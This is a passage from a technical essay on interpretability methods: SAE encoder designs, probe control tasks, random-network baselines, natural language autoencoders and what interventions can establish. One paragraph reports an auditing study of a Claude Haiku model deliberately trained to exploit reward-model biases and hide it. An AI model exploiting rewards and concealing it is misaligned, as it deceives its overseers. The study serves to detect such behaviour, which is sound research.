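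The result applies to latents chosen because a linear map responds to them. Other latents may act through attention, through several layers, or not at all. Like other interventions, the test shows that the model responds to a direction, but not that it can distinguish the corresponding feature from overlapping ones.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 used weights to compare latents that look alike. Two latents in one model usually respond to the word "green" and related text, and both promote green-related tokens. Both were active on the same token of a prompt asking what colour grass is, but suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. Their connections to later latents explained the difference. The second latent connected mainly to latents for colour codes on web pages, and suppressing it did change the answer to a question about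 the code for green.

To see how far this generalizes, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent could change the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group. The score is 0 if the right latent always comes first and 1 if it always comes last, so random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Average score |
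|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| Text and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Text and connections to later latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Knowing when a latent fires was hardly better than guessing, and knowing what reads it helped only modestly. Each connection between latents is a single number based on linear maps and weighted by how often the latents occur together, so it may miss effects that depend on nonlinear combinations. More simply, the use of only ten groups and a language model as judge could also explain the weak result.

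Each neuron reads its input in one step, so recent work on single neurons also has some bearing on the question. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* is mostly about what neurons write, however. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron can read a mixture of things even when its output is easy to name. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about who wrote a Gospel and one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name. The finding about outputs therefore doesn't show that each neuron reads one feature.

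Tigges and colleagues provide better evidence that the model can tolerate imperfect linear readings. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected expert layers to zero on every pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If interference mostly causes weak activations, it may do little harm even without more careful decoding. But the 92.2% figure isn't typical. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the forum author inneratom-ai applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. The Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

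Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, which also suggests that one-step readings account for much of the computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two versions of a tool that replaces all the remaining layers with one linear map. They build each map by averaging how the later parts of the model respond to small changes in the activation. The maps reveal intermediate concepts that the model uses in its reasoning, so linear readers can recover much of what a model uses. They can't show how much else it uses, because they detect only what is linearly readable.

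### An experiment that would decide it

None of this work shows a trained language model recovering a superposed feature that one of its own layers couldn't read in a single step. It doesn't rule this out either, and most of the methods would have missed such a feature. A better test would look for inputs on which a one-step reader and a deeper reader give different results, and check which result matches the model's behavior.

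Researchers could train an MLP encoder with a linear decoder on a middle layer of a language model, then select the latents that the best one-step reader can't reproduce. This reader should include normalization and gating, so that it doesn't underestimate what the model can read in one step. For each selected latent, they would first measure its effect on the output using inputs where both the encoder and the one-step reader detect it.

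The informative inputs are those on which the one-step reader wrongly detects a feature. In the three-dimensional example, e₁ + e₂ gives a strong reading along d₄ although feature four is absent. If later layers respond to e₁ + e₂ as they do to feature four, and the response weakens when researchers remove e₁, the model is reading linearly and makes the same error. If they don't respond, the model distinguishes e₁ + e₂ from feature four, as the deeper encoder does. Researchers could then hold the next layer's output fixed to test whether the distinction depends on that layer.

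Three precautions would matter. The false alarms should come from real text, because models can react strangely to artificial activations, as the experiments on the weekday circle suggest. The test should use combinations of features that do not occur in the encoder's training data. And the same procedure should fail on a model with random weights, since a flexible enough reader can appear to reveal an algorithm even there.

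The answer could well differ between layers, with more multi-step reading early in the network and almost none near the output. If the two readers rarely disagree on real text, a single-layer encoder loses little, whatever the model does when they disagree.

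## Does an interpretable latent belong to the model or to the encoder?

O'Neill and colleagues treat the MLP encoder's higher interpretability scores on GPT-2 Small as an answer to the worry that strong encoders extract features the transformer does not use. But they introduce the experiment with a different worry, that powerful encoders might learn "unnatural features" that people can't interpret. The scores address this second worry, but they don't depend on GPT-2's later layers, except through the list of promoted tokens that GPT-4o saw. They conclude that better encoders can improve feature extraction "without compromising feature validity", but if a valid feature is one that the model uses, they did not measure validity on GPT-2.

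The score can even favor a latent that describes the model less accurately. Suppose the model detects feature four with the imperfect threshold neuron described earlier, and each feature is active on 10% of inputs, so that feature four is absent in about 20% of the cases where the neuron fires. A latent that copies this neuron describes the model better than one that detects feature four exactly. But a judge who knows only the explanation "feature four is present" will wrongly predict that the copy is inactive in that 20% of cases. The judge's predictions for the copy then have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89, while those for the exact latent have an F1 of 1. A strong encoder can therefore score higher by detecting the feature more accurately than the model does.

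### Probes that learn the task themselves

Researchers who use probes had a similar argument several years earlier. A probe is a classifier that predicts some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If the probe does well, the network may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned to tag words itself.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to estimate how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a tag drawn at random from the 45 real part-of-speech tags, and the word kept that tag in every context. They call this a control task. The network cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

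They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with about 40,000 training sentences.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so most of its extra power went into memorization. Even the linear probe memorized a lot, and dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

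The results were less clear-cut on a second task, predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy from 89.0% to 92.3%, but it also raised accuracy on the control task from 82.4% to 93.0%. The gain on the real task might come from information that the network stores nonlinearly or from the probe's own learning. Low selectivity gives reason to suspect the probe, but it doesn't show how much of the 3.3-point gain came from each source.

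Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the premise. They argue that the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the activation R and the property T. Any probe q gives a lower bound on this quantity:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activation, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average log loss. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view one should always use the best probe available, however complex. There is then no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding the answer, and Hewitt and Liang's question is a "false dichotomy".

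The argument is valid, but Pimentel and colleagues also show how little mutual information reveals about a network. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations of the language model BERT contain exactly as much information about a word's part of speech as the sentence itself. They accept this consequence, doubt that probing is well founded, and call for a formal definition of "ease of extraction", which is close to what Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure. The strongest probe is the right one for testing whether information is present, but a restricted probe is better for testing whether the network has made that information easy to read.

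Strong probes need a baseline, as weak ones do. Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT's activations with a control that kept only the identity of the word. The activations gave a higher estimate of the information about parts of speech than the control in only five of 11 languages. For grammatical relations between words, the activations did better in every language, but by at most 12%.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) changed the score instead of the probe. It kept one of Hewitt and Liang's unselective probes but measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels, so a probe that has to memorize them scores worse.

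*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a weakness in the control task. A probing method that seemed to learn little by itself in the paper's other tests still got 74.48% of the random tags right. A random tag depends only on the word, and the network may represent the word's identity very clearly. High accuracy on the control task can therefore be partly due to the network rather than the probe.

### A control task for an encoder

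Random tags don't carry over directly to SAEs because SAEs aren't trained on labels. One could train an MLP encoder to output random tags, and it would probably do well, but SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations.

As explained earlier, a latent whose inputs share no direction is of little use with a linear decoder. Suppose a latent fires for 100 unrelated words, and for each word the part of the activation that other latents leave unexplained has length one and is perpendicular to the parts for all the other words. The best shared direction overlaps with each of these by 1/√100, or 0.1. The latent can therefore remove at most 1% of the unexplained squared length, and it is useless if the sparsity penalty λ is 0.2 or more. This makes the kind of memorization that Hewitt and Liang found a small danger here. The remaining danger is a latent like "giraffe" in the earlier image model, whose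 inputs share a direction although the model never reads the property.

As a control, researchers could plant a feature by adding a fixed vector to stored activations whenever the current word begins with a vowel. The model can't have used this vector, because it was added after the model produced the activations. An SAE with any encoder should find the vector if it is large enough. The resulting latent should be easy to explain, so it would get a high interpretability score, and it would fit a linear decoder perfectly, but it would not be a feature of the model.

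Researchers could measure what depth adds by planting four properties in the format of the three-dimensional example, along three perpendicular directions in which the activations hardly vary. A single-layer encoder can't read the fourth property reliably, but an MLP encoder can. By counting how many such properties each encoder recovers at various strengths, researchers could measure how readily it forms latents from structure that the model never used.

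A control also has to target the specific shortcut that the encoder might use. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often at early positions, so a probe could score well by recognizing the position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model (an AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

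For SAE latents, the most obvious shortcut is the identity of the current token. Researchers could replace each activation with the average activation for its token, train the same SAE on these averages, and compare the scores. This is the SAE counterpart of Pimentel and colleagues' control. If the MLP encoder kept its lead on the averaged activations, the lead would have little to do with what GPT-2 computes from context.

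### Random networks and random dictionaries

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) came close to running such a control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. As another control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and tested explanations for 100 latents from each SAE.

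For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random models overlapped, while the control with fresh random vectors scored near chance. So a network can produce interpretable latents without training, as long as each token enters it as the same vector each time. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure and that random layers preserve or even strengthen it.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, it was lower and did not increase with depth, and latents tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. Some of the few published examples of the MLP encoder's latents, such as one for "than" in comparisons, are also tied to single words. Measuring the spread for both encoders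 would show whether the MLP's latents score well because they are simpler.

In small models such as Pythia-70M, random weights gave noticeably lower scores than trained ones, and GPT-2 Small is closer in size to those models than to one with 6.9 billion parameters. High scores on GPT-2 Small may therefore depend more on what the model learned than they would for a large model, which favors O'Neill and colleagues. To test this, one could train both encoders on a copy of GPT-2 Small with random weights and see whether the 0.23 gap between their median scores remains.

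In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE instead of the model. They trained three kinds of baseline SAE on Gemma-2-2B: one with a random, frozen dictionary, one with random, frozen encoder weights, and a "soft-frozen" one whose dictionary directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The best of these baselines scored almost as well as ordinary SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting a concept from a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of causal editing.

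The soft-frozen SAEs are less random than they sound, because they still have plenty of room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have an overlap of 0.6 with any perpendicular direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. The fully frozen SAEs did clearly worse on some measures. At about 160 active latents, they explained 58% to 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary JumpReLU SAE, and only about 30% of the latents with frozen encoder weights had interpretability scores above 0.7.

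On one measure, though, an SAE with a fully random dictionary did as well as a fully trained one. With about 225 active latents per activation, the best single latent in each predicted a concept with 70% accuracy. Only the encoder had learned anything in the random-dictionary SAE, so a latent can track a concept well even if its dictionary direction is random. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

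Both studies used only single-layer encoders. A more flexible encoder might do even better with a random dictionary, so the frozen dictionary is a natural control for the MLP. If an MLP encoder still had a median score near 0.83 with random directions, the score would reflect how well the encoder sorts text, not the quality of the dictionary.

The benchmarks are another source of doubt. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six measures from SAEBench, a widely used test suite. Rerunning the automated interpretability test on one SAE with different random seeds barely changed the score, and Chanin estimates that a difference of at least 0.016 between two single runs is reliable. If a similar threshold applies to Korznikov and colleagues' test, the difference between 0.87 and 0.90 is real but small. O'Neill and colleagues' gap of 0.23 is much too large to come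 from this kind of noise, though they used a different score.

A measure can have low noise and still be invalid. Chanin checked several measures against synthetic data with known features, but could not check automated interpretability this way because it needs real text. The 35 SAEs in that check included matching pursuit SAEs, which have a stronger encoder than usual, but none had an MLP encoder.

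### When the encoder is a language model

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the encoder with an entire language model. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word and writes a few short passages of English about it. The reconstructor, a copy cut off at the layer the activation came from, predicts the activation from this text. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a good reconstruction.

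For three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance. The code is ordinary English, so the latents don't need to be explained separately. But neither the encoder nor the decoder is simple, and the verbalizer already has a great deal of knowledge about the world before it receives any activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer things that the activation doesn't encode. They consider this less likely than if they had asked a model about the whole text, because the verbalizer receives only one activation.

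The explanations contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were correct more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby positions were more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the explanations for themes and check important findings by other means.

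An audit of a deliberately misaligned model shows how hard it is to separate the reader's contribution from the model's. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents with access to an NLA could discover the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data, but agents with SAEs could not do so reliably. Some of the NLA's explanations named the Oxford study.

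The NLA's own training data did not include the invented documents, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, which had been trained on them. A faint trace of a bias in the activation might therefore have been enough for the verbalizer to recall the study by itself. However, NLAs for a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, which counts against this explanation because their verbalizers presumably started with the same knowledge. A cleaner control would start the verbalizer from a version of Haiku that had not been trained on the documents. This should be feasible, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say informally that NLAs transfer well between versions of a model.

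They used something like a control task, but only to choose how strongly to feed the activation into the verbalizer. They trained the verbalizer once on correct pairs of activations and summaries and once on randomized pairs, then picked the strength with the largest difference in loss. The same comparison could help test whether an explanation depends on the activation or is what the verbalizer would have written anyway.

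*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests NLAs on facts that a model may represent but not state, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. Researchers know the right answer in advance, but a correct output shows only that the activation contains enough evidence to work out the language. The model may have worked it out, or the verbalizer may have done so from traces of grammar and word choice in the activation.

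Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training objective wrongly rewards explanations for identifying an activation, even if they don't correctly describe what it does in the model, because identifying it is enough to reconstruct it. In their example, an explanation includes a list of words that the activation responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list. The claim about a decision could then be false, or be replaced with a different claim, without affecting the score.

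Other results fit this criticism. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations from an earlier, independent version of the method picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the explanations did. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore also scores explanations with a separately trained reconstructor, which could expose a private code between the original pair. But that paper tests only whether each claim is true of the activation, not whether the explanation describes the model's later computation.

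Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the truth of an explanation affects how well the activation can be reconstructed from it, since removing true claims increased the error more than removing false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that all these claims were about the input text, and that true claims about a text also tend to be the ones that best identify its activation. This reply seems right. It means that a good reconstruction is not evidence for an explanation's claims about the model's reasons, though NLAs are still useful for generating hypotheses.

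Šekrst and Geld prefer intervention as the standard. In an experiment they cite, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced a "Texas" feature with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The features came from a second network trained to imitate the original, but the changed answer came from the original model. If the features had been described wrongly, the predicted change probably wouldn't have happened.

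### What interventions can establish

Interventions are the most direct way to connect a latent to a model, but some common ones don't test the encoder. Let fᵢ(x) be the encoder's value for latent i, dᵢ the latent's dictionary direction, and F the rest of the model.

Steering adds the dictionary direction dᵢ, scaled by a strength α, to an activation x and compares F(x + αdᵢ) with F(x). This comparison doesn't use the encoder's output, so an MLP encoder and a single-layer encoder that shared a dictionary would have identical steering results. Successful steering shows that the model responds to the direction, which is evidence about the dictionary, but it can't show that the encoder detects the feature when the model does.

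The same limit applies to steering with an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an explanation to replace a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse", reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference between them to the original activation. This changed Claude Opus 4.6's rhyme about half the time. The reconstructor produced a direction that affects the rhyme, but the experiment did not test the many other statements in the explanation.

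Loss after substitution compares F(x̂) with F(x), where x̂ is the full reconstruction. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, explain why this loss can give a different result from squared reconstruction error. If a model's output map multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error along the first adds 10,000 times as much to the output's squared error as an equal error along the second. They trained two kinds of SAE on differently scaled versions of the same information from language models. One reconstructed the unscaled version better in all 18 settings, while the other reconstructed the outputs better in 17. The MLP encoder's 10% reduction in error on GPT-2 Small could likewise come mostly from directions that barely affect the output, and a substitution test would show whether it does.

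But the model's later layers receive only the reconstruction, not the code. In the earlier dictionary with two perpendicular directions and their diagonals, the codes 2d₁ + d₂ and 2.12u + 0.71v produce the same activation, so the model's loss is the same with either. A strong encoder can therefore recover all of the model's performance and still choose the wrong latents.

Ablation does involve the encoder, because it compares F(x) with F(x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ), and the encoder's output fᵢ(x) determines where the intervention happens and how large it is. But a latent can pass the ablation test on every input where it is active and still not match what the model reads. In the three-dimensional example, suppose a neuron reads feature four along d₄ and outputs ReLU(d₄·x − 0.8), while an MLP encoder detects the feature exactly.

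| Activation | Encoder's value for feature four | Neuron's output | Output after ablation | Output after subtracting d₄ regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₄ | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| e₁ + d₄ | 1 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| e₁ + e₂ | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| e₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the latent switches the neuron off whenever the latent is active. Steering works too, since adding d₄ to an empty activation or to e₁ switches the neuron on. The reconstruction is perfect, so substituting it for the activation doesn't change the model's output. But the neuron also fires on e₁ + e₂, where feature four is absent and the latent is zero. Ablation can't reveal this mismatch because there is nothing to remove.

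A latent can also pass an ablation test because it combines several things that the model reads separately. Removing the "giraffe" latent from the earlier image model lowers all 50 measurements at once, so the output changes even though no later layer computes the species. Researchers could also remove the 50 components one at a time. If the separate effects add up to roughly the effect of removing the whole latent, there is little reason to think the model uses "giraffe" as a unit.

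Tests that change many latents at once are weaker still. Korznikov and colleagues used a causal editing test called RAVEL, which measures, for example, whether an edit can make a model treat Paris as a Japanese city without changing Paris's other properties. The edit copies a learned selection of latents from another city, such as Tokyo. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74, but SAEs with random dictionary directions still scored 0.57 to 0.62. With so many latents to choose from, a learned selection can produce a useful change even if no single latent corresponds to anything in the model.

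Two other SAEBench measures ablate latents but test the effect on probes the researchers trained, rather than on the model's behavior. Chanin found that when these measures ablated 500 latents, the scores fell as the SAEs received more training, and advises against using either.

A simple way to run the false-alarm test proposed earlier is to subtract the same amount of dᵢ whether or not the encoder detects the feature, as in the last column of the table. The neuron responds to this subtraction on e₁ + e₂ just as it does on d₄, whereas a later circuit that computed ReLU(√3·min(x₁, x₂, x₃)) would output zero on e₁ + e₂ both before and after. Subtracting only 0.1d₄ from e₁ + e₂ keeps the activation closer to a natural one and still distinguishes the neuron from the circuit, since the neuron's output falls from 0.35 to 0.25 while the circuit's stays at zero.

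## Encoder designs that keep features readable

To get latents that the model could also read, a researcher can limit the encoder to one reading step, or allow more steps but keep each one simple. The researcher can also use a training loss that rewards reconstructions that later layers handle correctly, or train an unrestricted MLP encoder and test its latents afterwards. None of these methods proves that a latent is a feature of the model, and some take much more work than others.

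### One linear map, different cutoffs

Most SAE encoders compute one linear projection per latent and keep the values above a cutoff. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows how the cutoff limits the region of activation space where a latent can be active.

ReLU and JumpReLU use a fixed cutoff for each latent, so each latent is active in a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. This guarantees that a single threshold neuron could detect when the latent is active. However, the encoder misses features that no flat boundary separates, such as feature four.

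TopK sets the cutoff separately for each activation so that k latents pass. Without biases, doubling an activation doubles every reading and leaves the same k on top, so the regions are wedges extending from the origin. This lets TopK separate some features that a flat boundary can't, as long as they differ in angle. However, it uses the same number of latents for simple and complicated features. TopK also loses the guarantee, because the cutoff depends on all the other latents and a single neuron computes only one reading.

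Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE to avoid these limits. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, a point in activation space, and its value depends on how close the activation is to that point:

zᵢ = ReLU(−γ‖x − wᵢ‖² − τ)

Here γ is a scaling constant, and the encoder sets τ for each activation so that the code adds up to 1. The squared distance expands to ‖x‖² − 2wᵢ·x + ‖wᵢ‖². The term ‖x‖² is the same for every latent, so τ absorbs it, leaving a linear reading with a bias. SpaDE therefore gets its extra power from the shared cutoff, as TopK does.

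This cutoff is enough to detect feature four. Suppose one latent has the prototype (1, 1, 1), three others have (−0.4, 1, 1), (1, −0.4, 1) and (1, 1, −0.4), and γ is 1.3. If weights are 0 or 1, the first latent is 1 whenever feature four is present and 0 otherwise. But the code's entries must add up to 1, so when the first latent is 1 the others are all zero, and d₄ and e₁ + d₄ get the same code. SpaDE is a poor fit for features that add up independently, and Hindupur and colleagues considered only concepts that exclude one another.

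SpaDE did well on data of that kind. In a two-dimensional test, no straight line could separate one cluster of points from the others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents for that cluster had an F1 of at most 0.5, while SpaDE's reached 1. In another test, five clusters filled between 6 and 126 of 128 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. SpaDE also had the most class-specific latents on the vision model DINOv2, though that test used ten classes of images and only 200 latents.

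### Reading what remains unexplained

A deeper encoder can also work by repeated linear readings. After each one, it subtracts what it has explained and reads the remainder. The simplest design of this kind is the matching pursuit SAE, or MP-SAE, which Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built as follows:

1. Start with an empty code and the residual r = x − b, where b is a learned constant vector.
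2. Find the latent j whose direction dⱼ has the largest dot product with r.
3. Add dⱼ·r to zⱼ, and subtract (dⱼ·r)dⱼ from r.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Each round lowers the squared error by (dⱼ·r)², so extra rounds never make the reconstruction worse, and a researcher can choose the number of rounds after training. A TopK SAE, by contrast, can get worse if k changes. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a companion paper, adds that MP-SAE needs no encoder matrix and so has half as many weights as a standard SAE with the same dictionary. The encoder is slower, though, because it compares the residual with the whole dictionary in every round.

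MP-SAE keeps some of the traceability of a single-layer encoder. If it picks latent i first and latent j second, the weight of j is

dⱼ·(x − (dᵢ·x)dᵢ) = (dⱼ − (dᵢ·dⱼ)dᵢ)·x

Leaving out b, this is a linear reading of the activation along a direction corrected for the overlap with dᵢ. For any one input, a researcher can therefore split each weight exactly into contributions from earlier layers. But the reading direction changes with the order of the picks, so the connection strength is not fixed.

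*From Flat to Hierarchical* tested MP-SAE on 20 artificial concepts arranged in a two-level tree, with general parents and more specific children. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs tended to merge children with their parents. MP-SAE recovered the structure of both levels unless concepts on the same level overlapped strongly. With the same number of active latents, it also reconstructed activations from four vision models better than the other SAEs did. The directions in its dictionaries overlapped more than those in the other SAEs, but the directions it selected for any one input overlapped less.

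Better reconstruction is weak evidence here, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found MP-SAE reconstructing well with the wrong features. The three-dimensional example shows how the algorithm can go wrong even with the right dictionary. On e₁ + e₂, the four readings are 1, 1, 0 and 1.155, so the algorithm first picks feature four, which is absent. The next two rounds add features one and two at 0.333 each, after which no positive reading is left. The final code is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 1.155), with a squared error of 0.44. Feature four's reading was exactly zero after the first round, but it stays in the code because a greedy method doesn't remove features it has already picked.

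*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* lets the encoder revise its choices. It starts from a zero code and repeats one update five times:

z ← AbsTopK(Sz + W(x − b))

AbsTopK keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, and S is a learned matrix. If S equaled I − WD, where D is the dictionary matrix, the expression in brackets would be z + W(x − b − Dz), which is the old code plus a linear reading of the residual. Training can produce a different S, so the steps may not have this meaning. S has an entry for every pair of latents, which comes to 16.8 million numbers for the 4,096 latents in the paper's experiments, compared with 3.1 million in W. For a dictionary the size of O'Neill and colleagues', S would have 285 million.

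The next table compares this encoder with an otherwise identical one-step version. "Overlap" is the number of active latents that two training runs share on an input, divided by the number active in either run.

| Activations | Error, one step | Error, five steps | Overlap, one step | Overlap, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random directions | 0.318 | 0.001 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Synthetic, clustered directions | 0.319 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
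| Pythia-160M | 0.179 | 0.148 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| DINOv2 | 0.237 | 0.191 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

On synthetic data the extra steps nearly solve the problem. On real models they improve reconstruction, but the active latents differ more between two runs. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of training. Another possible explanation is that real activations have no single best sparse code, so a more flexible encoder has more ways to reach a good reconstruction. When the reconstruction replaced the original activations, the language model's loss fell from 4.00 to 3.91. Accuracy at predicting concepts from latents stayed at 0.91, and the score for removing spurious correlations from a classifier fell from 0.35 to 0.29.

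Vompa combines a learned start with readings of the residual. IHT-SAE, named after iterative hard thresholding, begins with the code h of an ordinary TopK encoder. In each round it computes the residual r = x − b − Dh and then updates the code:

h ← ReLU(TopK(h + ηDᵀr))

Dᵀr contains the dot product of the residual with each dictionary direction, and η is a learned step size for that round. The result depends heavily on the starting code. For weights of 0 or 1, the TopK encoder described near the beginning finds the right active set and gives e₁ + e₂ the code (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). One round with η = 1 then corrects this to (1, 1, 0, 0). If the starting code comes from the dot products with the dictionary, feature four is active from the start and stays active, however many rounds follow at that step size.

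Vompa trained these encoders on an image model and a language model, with 32 latents active at a time. R² is the share of variance explained, and "added loss" is the increase in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

| Encoder | CLIP: R² | CLIP: added loss | Qwen3-4B: R² | Qwen3-4B: added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.7000 | 0.0558 | 0.9989 | 0.0996 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 rounds | 0.7509 | 0.0286 | 0.9989 | 0.0976 |
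| IHT-SAE, 8 rounds | 0.7576 | 0.0226 | 0.9989 | 0.1252 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 0.7584 | 0.0255 | 0.9988 | 0.1318 |
| MP-SAE, 32 rounds | 0.7623 | 0.0201 | 0.9990 | 0.0414 |

On CLIP, the two measures mostly agree. On Qwen3-4B, R² is nearly the same for all the encoders, but MP-SAE adds 58% less loss than TopK, and 16 rounds of IHT-SAE add 32% more. Results varied far less than that across three training runs per encoder. R² is probably so high because a few very large coefficients, which MP-SAE subtracts first, make up most of the variance, so an encoder can get the smaller coefficients badly wrong while barely lowering R².

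Reconstruction error therefore doesn't show how useful a code is to later layers. Hindupur and colleagues likewise argue in a blog post, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), that plots of reconstruction against sparsity are not enough to compare SAEs. Added loss is closer to what matters for later layers, but it too measures only the reconstruction as a whole. Running MP-SAE for 32 rounds or IHT-SAE for 16 also takes roughly 16 times as much computation as one TopK pass.

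### Training on what later layers do

One can also leave the encoder alone and change the loss. Apollo Research did this with end-to-end SAEs, which have an ordinary ReLU encoder and a linear decoder. During training, the reconstruction replaces the activation, the rest of the model runs with its weights frozen, and the loss is

KL(output with the SAE, original output) + sparsity penalty

The KL divergence measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The loss doesn't include the error in reconstructing the activation itself, so the SAE can drop anything that later layers don't use.

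However, the reconstruction may produce the right output through computations that the model doesn't normally use. Apollo Research found signs of this. Activations in later layers ended up far from their original values, and training runs with different random seeds learned quite different features. A second version of the loss therefore adds the squared error at every later layer, which made the features much more consistent between runs. The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, chosen because they increase the model's loss by similar amounts.

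| Training loss | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (standard) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The version with both terms preserved the model's predictions slightly better than the standard SAE while using about half as many active latents, and its latents were at least as interpretable. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

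This loss doesn't depend on the form of the encoder, so it would work with an MLP encoder too. But a stronger encoder would be more likely to compute part of the next-token prediction itself and write the result along a direction that passes straight to the output, so the term for later layers would be essential.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better features. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs in the ordinary way and used the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20–50% of the added loss, about as much as full end-to-end training did. A rank-two adjustment to the SAE captured more than half of the benefit, and combining several kinds of adjustment brought little further benefit. Karvonen infers that standard SAEs share an error that is easy to correct. Scores on SAEBench were mixed, so a large drop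 in added loss can evidently come without a general improvement in the latents. For ReLU SAEs, for instance, single latents predicted concepts better, but the SAEs did worse at removing spurious correlations.

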